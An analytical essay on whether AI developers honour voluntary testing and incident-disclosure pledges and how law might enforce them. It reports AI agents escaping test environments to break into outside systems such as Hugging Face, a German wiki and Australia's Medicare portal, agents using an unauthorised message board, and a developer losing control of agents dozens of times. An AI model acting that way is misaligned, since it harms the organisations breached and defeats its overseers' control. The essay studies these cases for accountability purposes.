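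OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

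This is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo itself considers the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. But the defence is a weak answer to the charge about the pledge. "Employee-like" already sets a rough standard, and employees don't normally need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. Anthropic had also shown a month earlier that a developer could offer much more. Since Altman gave no date, it is probably fairest to say that OpenAI has not yet kept his promise, and that it will have broken it if the pilot ends and nothing broader follows.

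It is less clear whom that would wrong. Anthropic has a weak claim, because Amodei committed his company before Altman replied and did not make that commitment conditional on OpenAI's. Someone who stayed at OpenAI because of the pledge, or a legislator who put off a law on outside evaluation because of it, would have a much stronger claim.

The Accord is also the commitment that matters for Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Tom's Hardware lists Google and Meta among the companies METR works with, so both have some experience with outside evaluation. But any of the four could keep the Accord's promise by hiring an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show.

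### Do developers treat the test as owed?

Whether developers conform, the first of Hart's three marks, depends on how much the norm is taken to include. The leading developers nearly always run some tests for dangerous capabilities before a major release, and they usually publish something about the results. They conform less well as the requirement becomes more demanding. Reports came late when competition was intense, outside testers often had too little time, and only one company provides employee-like access in roughly the promised form. The scores for the 2023 commitments followed much the same pattern. A sceptic could fairly say that developers do the testing that suits them.

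There is stronger evidence that developers accept criticism. Researchers at rival companies rebuked xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a report, and xAI published one a month later. Google answered the parliamentarians, and OpenAI answered its critics about embedded access. All three companies at least behaved as if they owed an explanation. It helped that the critics could point to something specific, whether a missing document or a phrase of Altman's. Many safety frameworks are worded so vaguely that critics usually can't do this.

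There is less evidence of the third mark, that people inside the companies treat the norm as a reason when they make decisions. The companies' public language is mixed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that independent assessments play a critical role, but describes the company as "inviting" experts to test its models, which implies that it may stop whenever it likes. Anthropic's announcement comes closer to the language of obligation, since it says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, although the company chose who would hold it to account.

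The leading American developers, at least, probably share a social rule that a company tests a major model for dangerous capabilities before release and reports on the tests. They face serious pressure to follow it, and Hart thought such pressure was what made a rule impose an obligation. The rule that independent outsiders must be able to check those tests is much less settled. Developers accept it in principle, but each still decides what it requires. It is harder to establish whether either rule makes developers act against their own interests, because the clearest delays of 2026 followed failures that would have worried any company.

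Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Outsiders have rarely been able to see how developers make those decisions. METR's team at Anthropic may now be able to watch what managers do when a launch is due and a test is unfinished, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR publish its conclusions about the company's practices. If an OpenAI employee told Apollo that managers had overruled the testers, Apollo could publish that only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo could prove it some other way.

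## Has disclosing incidents become a binding norm?

When a model does damage, other people can protect themselves only if somebody tells them about it. Developers have promised less about disclosing incidents than about testing. In 2023 they said they would share information about risks with governments and one another, but the Accord includes no commitment to report incidents to anyone outside the company. In the summer of 2026, several labs found that their AI agents had entered other people's computer systems, often during testing. Each lab then had to decide whom to tell and how soon.

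The table compares six cases by date, leaving aside how the agents got in.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer realised | When it told the victim | Who first told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Meta, 5 August |
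| OpenAI and a German wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Outside researchers, 4 September |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | The press; Google confirmed it around 19 September |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 23 September |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) are the companies' own accounts of the first two cases. The Australian case involved a portal that publishes statistics about the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs that case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

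The other three are less clear. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like Anthropic, disclosed their incidents months after they happened. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

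### Slow to notice or slow to tell

A company may disclose an incident late because it didn't notice it sooner or because it noticed and kept quiet. Only keeping quiet breaks a disclosure norm, although a company that fails to notice may be supervising its agents badly.

Most of Anthropic's delay in disclosing its three incidents came before it had noticed them. The earliest dates from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July, the day after it began looking. It notified the three organisations after the weekend and published an account three days later.

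OpenAI was slower to tell Australia. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but the company did not email the Australian agency until 10 September. The email came roughly twelve weeks after the breach and at least four weeks after OpenAI had noticed it.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack the day after connecting it to its own agents. That looks much quicker, but in late May a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

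Whether OpenAI "noticed" in May depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Peter French held that a decision is the company's if the right people made it in the right way. If the same test applies to knowledge, OpenAI noticed only when the news reached someone with the power to act on it. A company could then put off its duty to disclose by leaving bad news with junior staff. It would be safer for the duty to begin when any employee recognises that an agent has gone where it should not.

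Whether a company notices an incident also depends on how hard it looks, so a company that never reads its logs could honestly promise to disclose every incident it finds. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It already monitored many of its other training runs but had not turned the monitors on for these tests. Anthropic had to go through 141,006 test runs to find the six that had affected outsiders.

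Even after OpenAI told Australia, the government was slow to recognise what had happened. The company emailed an address for public reports of security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the message for a day and a half. The email described the matter as a "security vulnerability", though it did say that a model had read some internal files. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), in place since September 2025, covers telling software makers about flaws the company finds in their products, and the email reads like a notice of that kind. Reporting a flaw normally helps the owner, but OpenAI's agent had already used this one to take data that wasn't public. The agency confirmed the flaw and escalated the matter five days after OpenAI sent the email, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days.

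### What made them speak

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's systems. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. So when OpenAI worked out four days after the announcement that its own agents were responsible, it had reason to expect that investigators would find out too. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role the next day, but a company acting only out of self-interest might have been just as quick.

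Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of a norm. Anthropic found the incidents through its own review, and the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Its people seem to have treated the norm as a reason to report incidents nobody else would have discovered, which comes close to Hart's third mark. They also had a rival's example to follow, since Anthropic says OpenAI's admission two days earlier prompted its review.

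Anthropic's disclosure also has less flattering possible explanations. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environment and helped with the review, so the incidents might have become public anyway. Disclosing was also easier after OpenAI had gone first, and Anthropic used its announcement to list ways in which its incidents were less bad than OpenAI's, including that its newest model stopped once it identified the target as real.

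Meta's disclosure came six days after Anthropic's and may have followed the same example, though the dates alone don't prove it. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described further incidents, which two outside testing partners had identified. In the wiki case, OpenAI acknowledged its silence only the day after the researchers published, and Google confirmed its May test only after a press report.

The Medicare case is mixed evidence. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach, although Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed it and the company could probably have said nothing. But the public heard about it from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. A week before he spoke, OpenAI had published reports on six other incidents, one of them from October 2025. It did not include the Medicare breach, which it had known about for at least five weeks. It may have been waiting for the Australian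 government, which it had emailed six days before publishing the reports.

It is unclear what part the law played. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode, according to Fortune (2026), but European law may have required a report to the European Commission. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when. If the report arrived before the researchers published, a legal duty had worked, but without informing the public. If it arrived afterwards, the researchers probably prompted that report too.

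A prompt disclosure can also be incomplete. By the end of July OpenAI had found that the agents had reached more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). In August METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page analysis of the attack, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The agents had posted their first message in May and were still moving through OpenAI's own network on 19 July. OpenAI described those periods itself, but it did not ask METR and Redwood to check whether it could have noticed sooner.

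### "Not good enough"

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government and called the way it had done so "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. In October OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary hearing that its response had been "not good enough".

This is a clear case of accepted criticism, Hart's second mark. When OpenAI said that its response was not good enough, it accepted that there was a standard and that it had fallen short. It could have argued instead that it owed Australia no notice, or that four weeks was reasonable for a complicated investigation. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that in September the company had called its disclosures in general "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", a more guarded description that did not concede that it had wronged anyone.

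OpenAI's apology at the hearing is weak evidence of a binding norm. The company was speaking to legislators in a country that may pass an AI safety law in 2027, so it had good reason to sound sorry even if it thought the complaint unfair. The prime minister had also already made the delay public. And "not good enough" doesn't specify what would have been enough, whether that was a week, a day or a phone call instead of an email. Without accepting a deadline, a company can disclose late again and repeat the same apology. Stronger evidence would be OpenAI telling the next unsuspecting victim within days and giving the Medicare case as its reason.

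Anthropic took responsibility differently, writing that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a culture of blameless reviews. Engineers hold such reviews because people hide their mistakes when they expect punishment. This is a sensible way to find out what went wrong, but by writing "as if", Anthropic stopped short of telling the three organisations that it had wronged them.

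Notifying victims and informing the public are probably best treated as separate norms. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window should tell the neighbour, even if he never promised to. Likewise, a developer whose agent enters a hospital's computers owes the hospital a warning, because the hospital may need to change its passwords. The hospital is clearly entitled to complain if it isn't warned, whereas it was hard to say who could complain about a broken public safety pledge. Developers also seem to think they owe victims this warning. In the Hugging Face, Anthropic and Medicare cases, the developer told the victims, or tried to, no later than it told the public.

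It is less clear that developers owe the public an account, and they don't agree on what one should contain. After the wiki episode, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing incidents, according to Gizmodo. Eleven days later, OpenAI said that no industry-wide framework set explicit standards for disclosing misalignment. That statement is partly an excuse, since nobody can break a standard that doesn't exist. It is also an attempt to create one, like Truman's claim to the continental shelf. The attempt will have succeeded if other developers publish on similar terms and complain when one doesn't.

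### Why silence is tempting

Disclosure is harder to sustain than testing, which benefits the developer directly, for example by revealing faults it can fix before launch. A developer that discloses an incident may face lawsuits, lost customers and hostile hearings, while its rivals learn from the incident without facing these consequences. OpenAI's admission in July led Anthropic to find its own incidents, and Anthropic then compared itself favourably with OpenAI.

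Failure to disclose an incident is also hard to detect, because a company that has hidden an incident looks just like one that hasn't had any. By contrast, when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, anyone could see that the report was missing.

Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a developer 10. If the developer stays silent and outsiders find out, it loses the same 10 plus a further penalty P, because people now know that it hid the incident. If the chance of exposure is q, silence costs q(10 + P) on average. Disclosure is cheaper only if

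q(10 + P) > 10, which means P > 10(1 − q)/q.

When the chance of exposure is one in two, the penalty for hiding the incident has to exceed 10, which is the harm the incident itself does to the developer. When the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 90.

The chance of exposure was probably high in the Hugging Face case, because the victim had caught the intruder and gone to the authorities. It was presumably much lower for the organisations that Anthropic's models entered, and for a government portal where nobody seems to have noticed anything for twelve weeks. Outsiders can raise the chance, as the Nightingale researchers did when they rebuilt the wiki's deleted pages from its edit history. Agents may leave similar traces elsewhere, but few victims have researchers going through their old records. Each employee who knows about an incident also makes exposure more likely.

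If critics treat a company that discloses an incident as harshly as one that is caught hiding it, P is zero, and a company does better by staying silent whenever it has any chance of avoiding detection. People who want disclosure should therefore be noticeably angrier about concealment than about the incidents themselves. Some reactions in July fit this pattern. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, and Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

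### What a shared channel would need

On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing incidents, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and said it hoped others would adopt similar standards. The framework is a useful draft of what a shared channel for reporting incidents might look like, partly because its gaps are easy to see.

OpenAI's definition of what to report covers any behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It includes both hiding a mistake in a summary and breaking into a government website. The definition is good for collecting reports but too broad for deciding which ones to publish, so OpenAI's own staff decide case by case. To hold each other to a rule, developers would need a narrower set of incidents that is hard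 to dispute. They might agree to report every time an agent enters a system without its owner's permission, even if it does no harm.

OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. It has set no deadline for complex cases. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that this category is meant particularly for cases involving third parties and would have included the Hugging Face attack. So the framework sets targets only for the incidents least likely to have hurt an outsider. If the twelve-day target had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to disclose it by 28 August, nearly two weeks before it did. With the breach treated as a complex case, OpenAI could have taken just as long under the new framework without missing any target.

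A shared rule could set a short deadline for warning the victim and a longer one for telling the public, to give the victim time for repairs. The victim should not control the second deadline. On 18 September a senior official at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". The agency had taken the portal offline three days earlier, so secrecy was no longer needed to stop others from attacking it. Officials were still checking their logs, which might justify a short delay, but they were also worried about media coverage. An embarrassed victim may want silence as much as the developer does. A fixed limit, like those security researchers give software makers, would stop the two from delaying publication indefinitely.

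Somebody also has to receive the reports and pass them on. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. But the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated a month after Anthropic's own announcement. The monitor draws on news reports, so it can't reveal an incident that a company has kept to itself. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. That would give the reports a regular recipient, but the recipient would also need staff who know what to do with them, as the Medicare emails showed.

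Developers already have a private channel for warning each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A lab can use the channel without publicly admitting a problem, so it has less to lose by speaking up. But victims and the public don't have access to it. It also isn't clear that the channel worked in July, because Anthropic says its review was prompted by what OpenAI disclosed on July 21, the same day OpenAI told the public.

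People who report incidents will want protection from reprisal. Any OpenAI employee may flag an incident under the company's framework, but if managers decide against publishing it, she may need someone outside the company to take it to, and a promise that the company won't punish her for doing so. Companies will want protection too, since a candid report is useful to anyone suing them. Full immunity would be unfair to victims, who would lose their claims because the company had disclosed the incident to someone else. It would be fairer to treat a prompt report as grounds for leniency and a late one as a separate offence, so that a company that comes forward promptly faces a much lighter penalty than one that gets caught.

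## When does the law enforce a voluntary promise?

Existing laws against deceiving customers may apply when a developer promises to test every model and then does not, because customers may have bought a model because of the promise. A developer avoids that risk if it says nothing about its tests. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine on the 2023 promises, pointed out that the announcement included no means of enforcement. But it added that a company that broke its public promise might have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

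### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC treats a practice, including an omission, as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning it would probably affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

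The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, told customers that it would not rent out their personal information without their consent. It then rented out that information, including details about customers' children, and later rewrote the policy to permit this. In 2004 Gateway settled FTC charges that the rentals were deceptive and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one.

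AI developers also rewrite their policies. If a developer openly drops a pledge, the FTC could hardly accuse it of deceiving people who buy its products afterwards. Earlier customers have a stronger complaint, but they can usually cancel a subscription, whereas Gateway's customers could not take back their children's details.

Gateway had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A developer might therefore pay very little in fines for its first broken promise but a great deal for its second.

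The FTC is now investigating AI companies on this basis. On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed a probe into possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that two weeks later the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI but declined to comment further. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* relays a report that the FTC wants documents about incidents and safeguards, and some marketing material. The FTC would need both kinds of material to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. As far as is publicly known, the probe had not led to a complaint by early December.

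Even a successful case would only require a developer to be honest about testing, so the developer could stop testing without deceiving anyone if it announced the change. A promise may also not cover every model. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that where the White House commitments of 2023 mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than anything then on the market. A company could therefore release a weaker model untested without breaking its promise.

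### California's case against OpenAI

States have similar laws, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used one to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

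The state relies on two old kinds of law. Its unfair competition statute prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community, such as storing explosives in a town, whatever anyone promised. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the challenged practices (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

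During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state complains that OpenAI has otherwise handed over little except blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

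Bonta also has a binding agreement with OpenAI, which he signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. It requires, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety of each model (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico). OpenAI already had such a committee, but the practice became a legal duty when the company promised Bonta, in exchange for clearance to restructure, that it would keep one.

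### Carelessness and custom

Someone injured by a model can sue the developer for negligence, whether or not the developer promised anything. The victim has to show that the developer owed them reasonable care and failed to take it, and that this failure caused the harm. Courts often judge what care was reasonable by what others in the same business do, so a voluntary norm can count against a company that never agreed to it. If nearly every leading lab tests for dangerous capabilities before a major release, a lab that doesn't will have trouble persuading a jury that it was careful.

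But following the custom isn't a complete defence. In March 1928 the tug T. J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

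OpenAI's remark that every major lab has the same problem resembles the tug owner's argument. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, a court could accept that no lab reliably contained its agents and still find that all of them should have. OpenAI could reply that a radio was a proven device that anyone could buy, whereas nobody has a proven way to contain a very capable agent. That is a good reply about containment in general, but it is weaker for monitoring software that OpenAI already had and had not switched on for those tests.

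Courts are more cautious about using a company's own rules against it. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a wet floor relied on the store's manual, and the trial judge told the jury that the manual reflected what Wal-Mart considered ordinary care. Indiana's supreme court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does and that the law should encourage this. A jury may still hear about the manual. Under the court's reasoning, a lab that promised eight weeks of testing and did six would not automatically be negligent.

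Negligence law also provides no remedy for a breach that hurts nobody. If someone is hurt but the skipped test would not have found the fault, skipping it did not cause the harm, so a negligence claim based on that omission fails.

### What the shareholders were told

Google, Meta and Nvidia have long been publicly traded. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). A public company may not mislead investors about anything that matters to its share price. Shareholders who sue for fraud normally have to prove that the company knew its statement was false, or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. However, a company can be liable for a serious misstatement in the document with which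 it first offers its shares, even if the mistake was honest.

Securities law can penalize a company for misleading investors about safety. After one of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018, the company publicly called the model "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although an internal review had identified a safety problem with its flight-control software. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors. The commission did not need to prove that the software caused the crash.

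Anthropic's offering document is much more guarded than its public statements. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. It does commit to keep checking models before release (Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. About a month later, Anthropic postponed its next large training run without waiting for other developers.

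Amodei sounded bolder on the day of the listing, when he wrote that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A shareholder would find this promise hard to use in court because it depends on Anthropic's own confidence. But an internal email showing that managers lacked that confidence and launched to meet a sales target would be good evidence of fraud.

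This protects shareholders. If a lab skips a test and its share price rises because it beat a rival to market, the shareholders have lost nothing. A hospital harmed because the lab skipped the test gets nothing from a shareholder lawsuit.

### Laws that make companies keep their own rules

Some newer statutes require developers to write safety rules for themselves. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the most direct. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, the framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages models it runs only internally. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach, and Illinois's SB 315 is similar.

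| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Similar large developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
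| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

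Some of the silent revisions that Zhu found would have violated SB 53. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The statute also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But it lets each developer decide how strict its framework is, so a company can weaken a commitment if it explains why.

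SB 53 requires developers to report only critical safety incidents, which it defines mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether a developer must report a similar incident may depend on whether the agents' conduct counts as this kind of deception.

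A million dollars is also not much to these companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so it would take in enough to cover the maximum fine for one violation in about eight minutes. The European law probably worries developers more, because a fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September would be about $1 billion.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whatever the providers have promised. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory can point to the code to show that it is complying with the Act, while Meta is still bound by the Act and has to convince the Commission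 in some other way.

California has also considered giving legal status to those who check AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI systems, and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a public register and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register could supply part of what the Accord lacks, since the state could remove an auditor that sold favourable reports. The protection in SB 813 is riskier, because a developer that can choose its certifier has a strong incentive to look for a lenient one.

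### Has anyone broken a published framework?

Several people have accused developers of breaking voluntary safety promises, but no court or regulator is publicly known to have found that any did. In May 2025, before SB 53 was law, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that Anthropic might have abandoned a 2023 promise when it released Claude 4 Opus. The company had said it would define the tests for its next, stricter tier of safeguards before training a model that needed the current tier. Anthropic had since revised the policy containing that promise, so the dispute was largely about whether a company can release itself from its own commitments.

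The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards in case such a model worked against its developer. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

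If OpenAI is right about what it meant, it drafted the framework badly but did not break it. A court would have to decide whether to read an ambiguous promise as its author intended or as an outsider would understand it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the same approach would make sense here, since a company that benefits from its own ambiguity has little reason to write clearly. The attorney general could ask the company to correct the text before seeking a fine, since it would be harsh to fine a company for a reading it could not have anticipated.

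Bonta's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI more broadly of not following its internal policies. The complaint's first page cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes but not SB 53, though California's unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. Whichever statute he uses, Bonta needs staff who can tell whether a company followed a technical policy. In late 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

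### Washington against the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI development. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws, arguing that fifty sets of rules would hold the industry back (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). In July the FTC asked for comments on a statement that some state laws already conflict with federal ones. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, and a president cannot simply repeal California's laws.

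Congress could override state AI laws. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In return, large developers would have had to publish frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). The two later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state obligations on developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)), so her version may have better prospects than the original.

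Both sides have a reasonable case on federal preemption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, warned that states might define the same product differently, which would particularly hurt small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The March blueprint and the FRONTIER Act would preserve general laws against fraud. So even if Congress overrode SB 53 completely, California could probably still sue a developer that lied about its tests.

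### One broken sentence

Suppose a lab sells its models to hospitals, publishes the sentence "We test every model before release," and then releases one untested. The table shows the possible legal consequences, and whether the lab would have faced less legal risk if it had written "We aim to test our models as appropriate."

| Route | What could happen | Would the vaguer sentence have helped? |
|---|---|---|
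| FTC | An order against misleading customers, with fines if the lab disobeys | Mostly |
| California's unfair competition law | A court order and up to $2,500 per violation | Mostly |
| Negligence | Damages, if the model hurts someone and a test would have prevented it | Hardly |
| Investor law | Damages or a penalty, if the lab misled investors | Mostly |
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million, if the sentence is in the lab's framework or misleads people about catastrophic risk | Partly |
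| EU AI Act | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, if the model poses systemic risk | No |

The precise sentence is false once the untested model goes on sale, and a hospital would care. In California the penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 10,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $25 million. If the lab had made the promise directly to a hospital, the hospital might also enforce it without a contract, because American courts sometimes hold people to promises that others reasonably relied on. The lab's best defence would be that it had run some brief automatic check and that this was a "test", since the sentence doesn't define the word.

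With the vaguer sentence, the FTC would have to show that the lab did not aim to test, or that customers reasonably took the words to promise more than their literal meaning. Investors would face the same difficulty, and courts often dismiss such language as optimism that nobody relies on. Under SB 53, the lab would still have to describe its approach to testing and publish the results of any assessment, but it could argue that it had judged a test inappropriate this time. Vague wording protects a company against laws that enforce its promise, but does little against negligence law or the AI Act, because the duty to be careful under those laws doesn't depend on the promise.

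### Do companies promise less when promises are enforceable?

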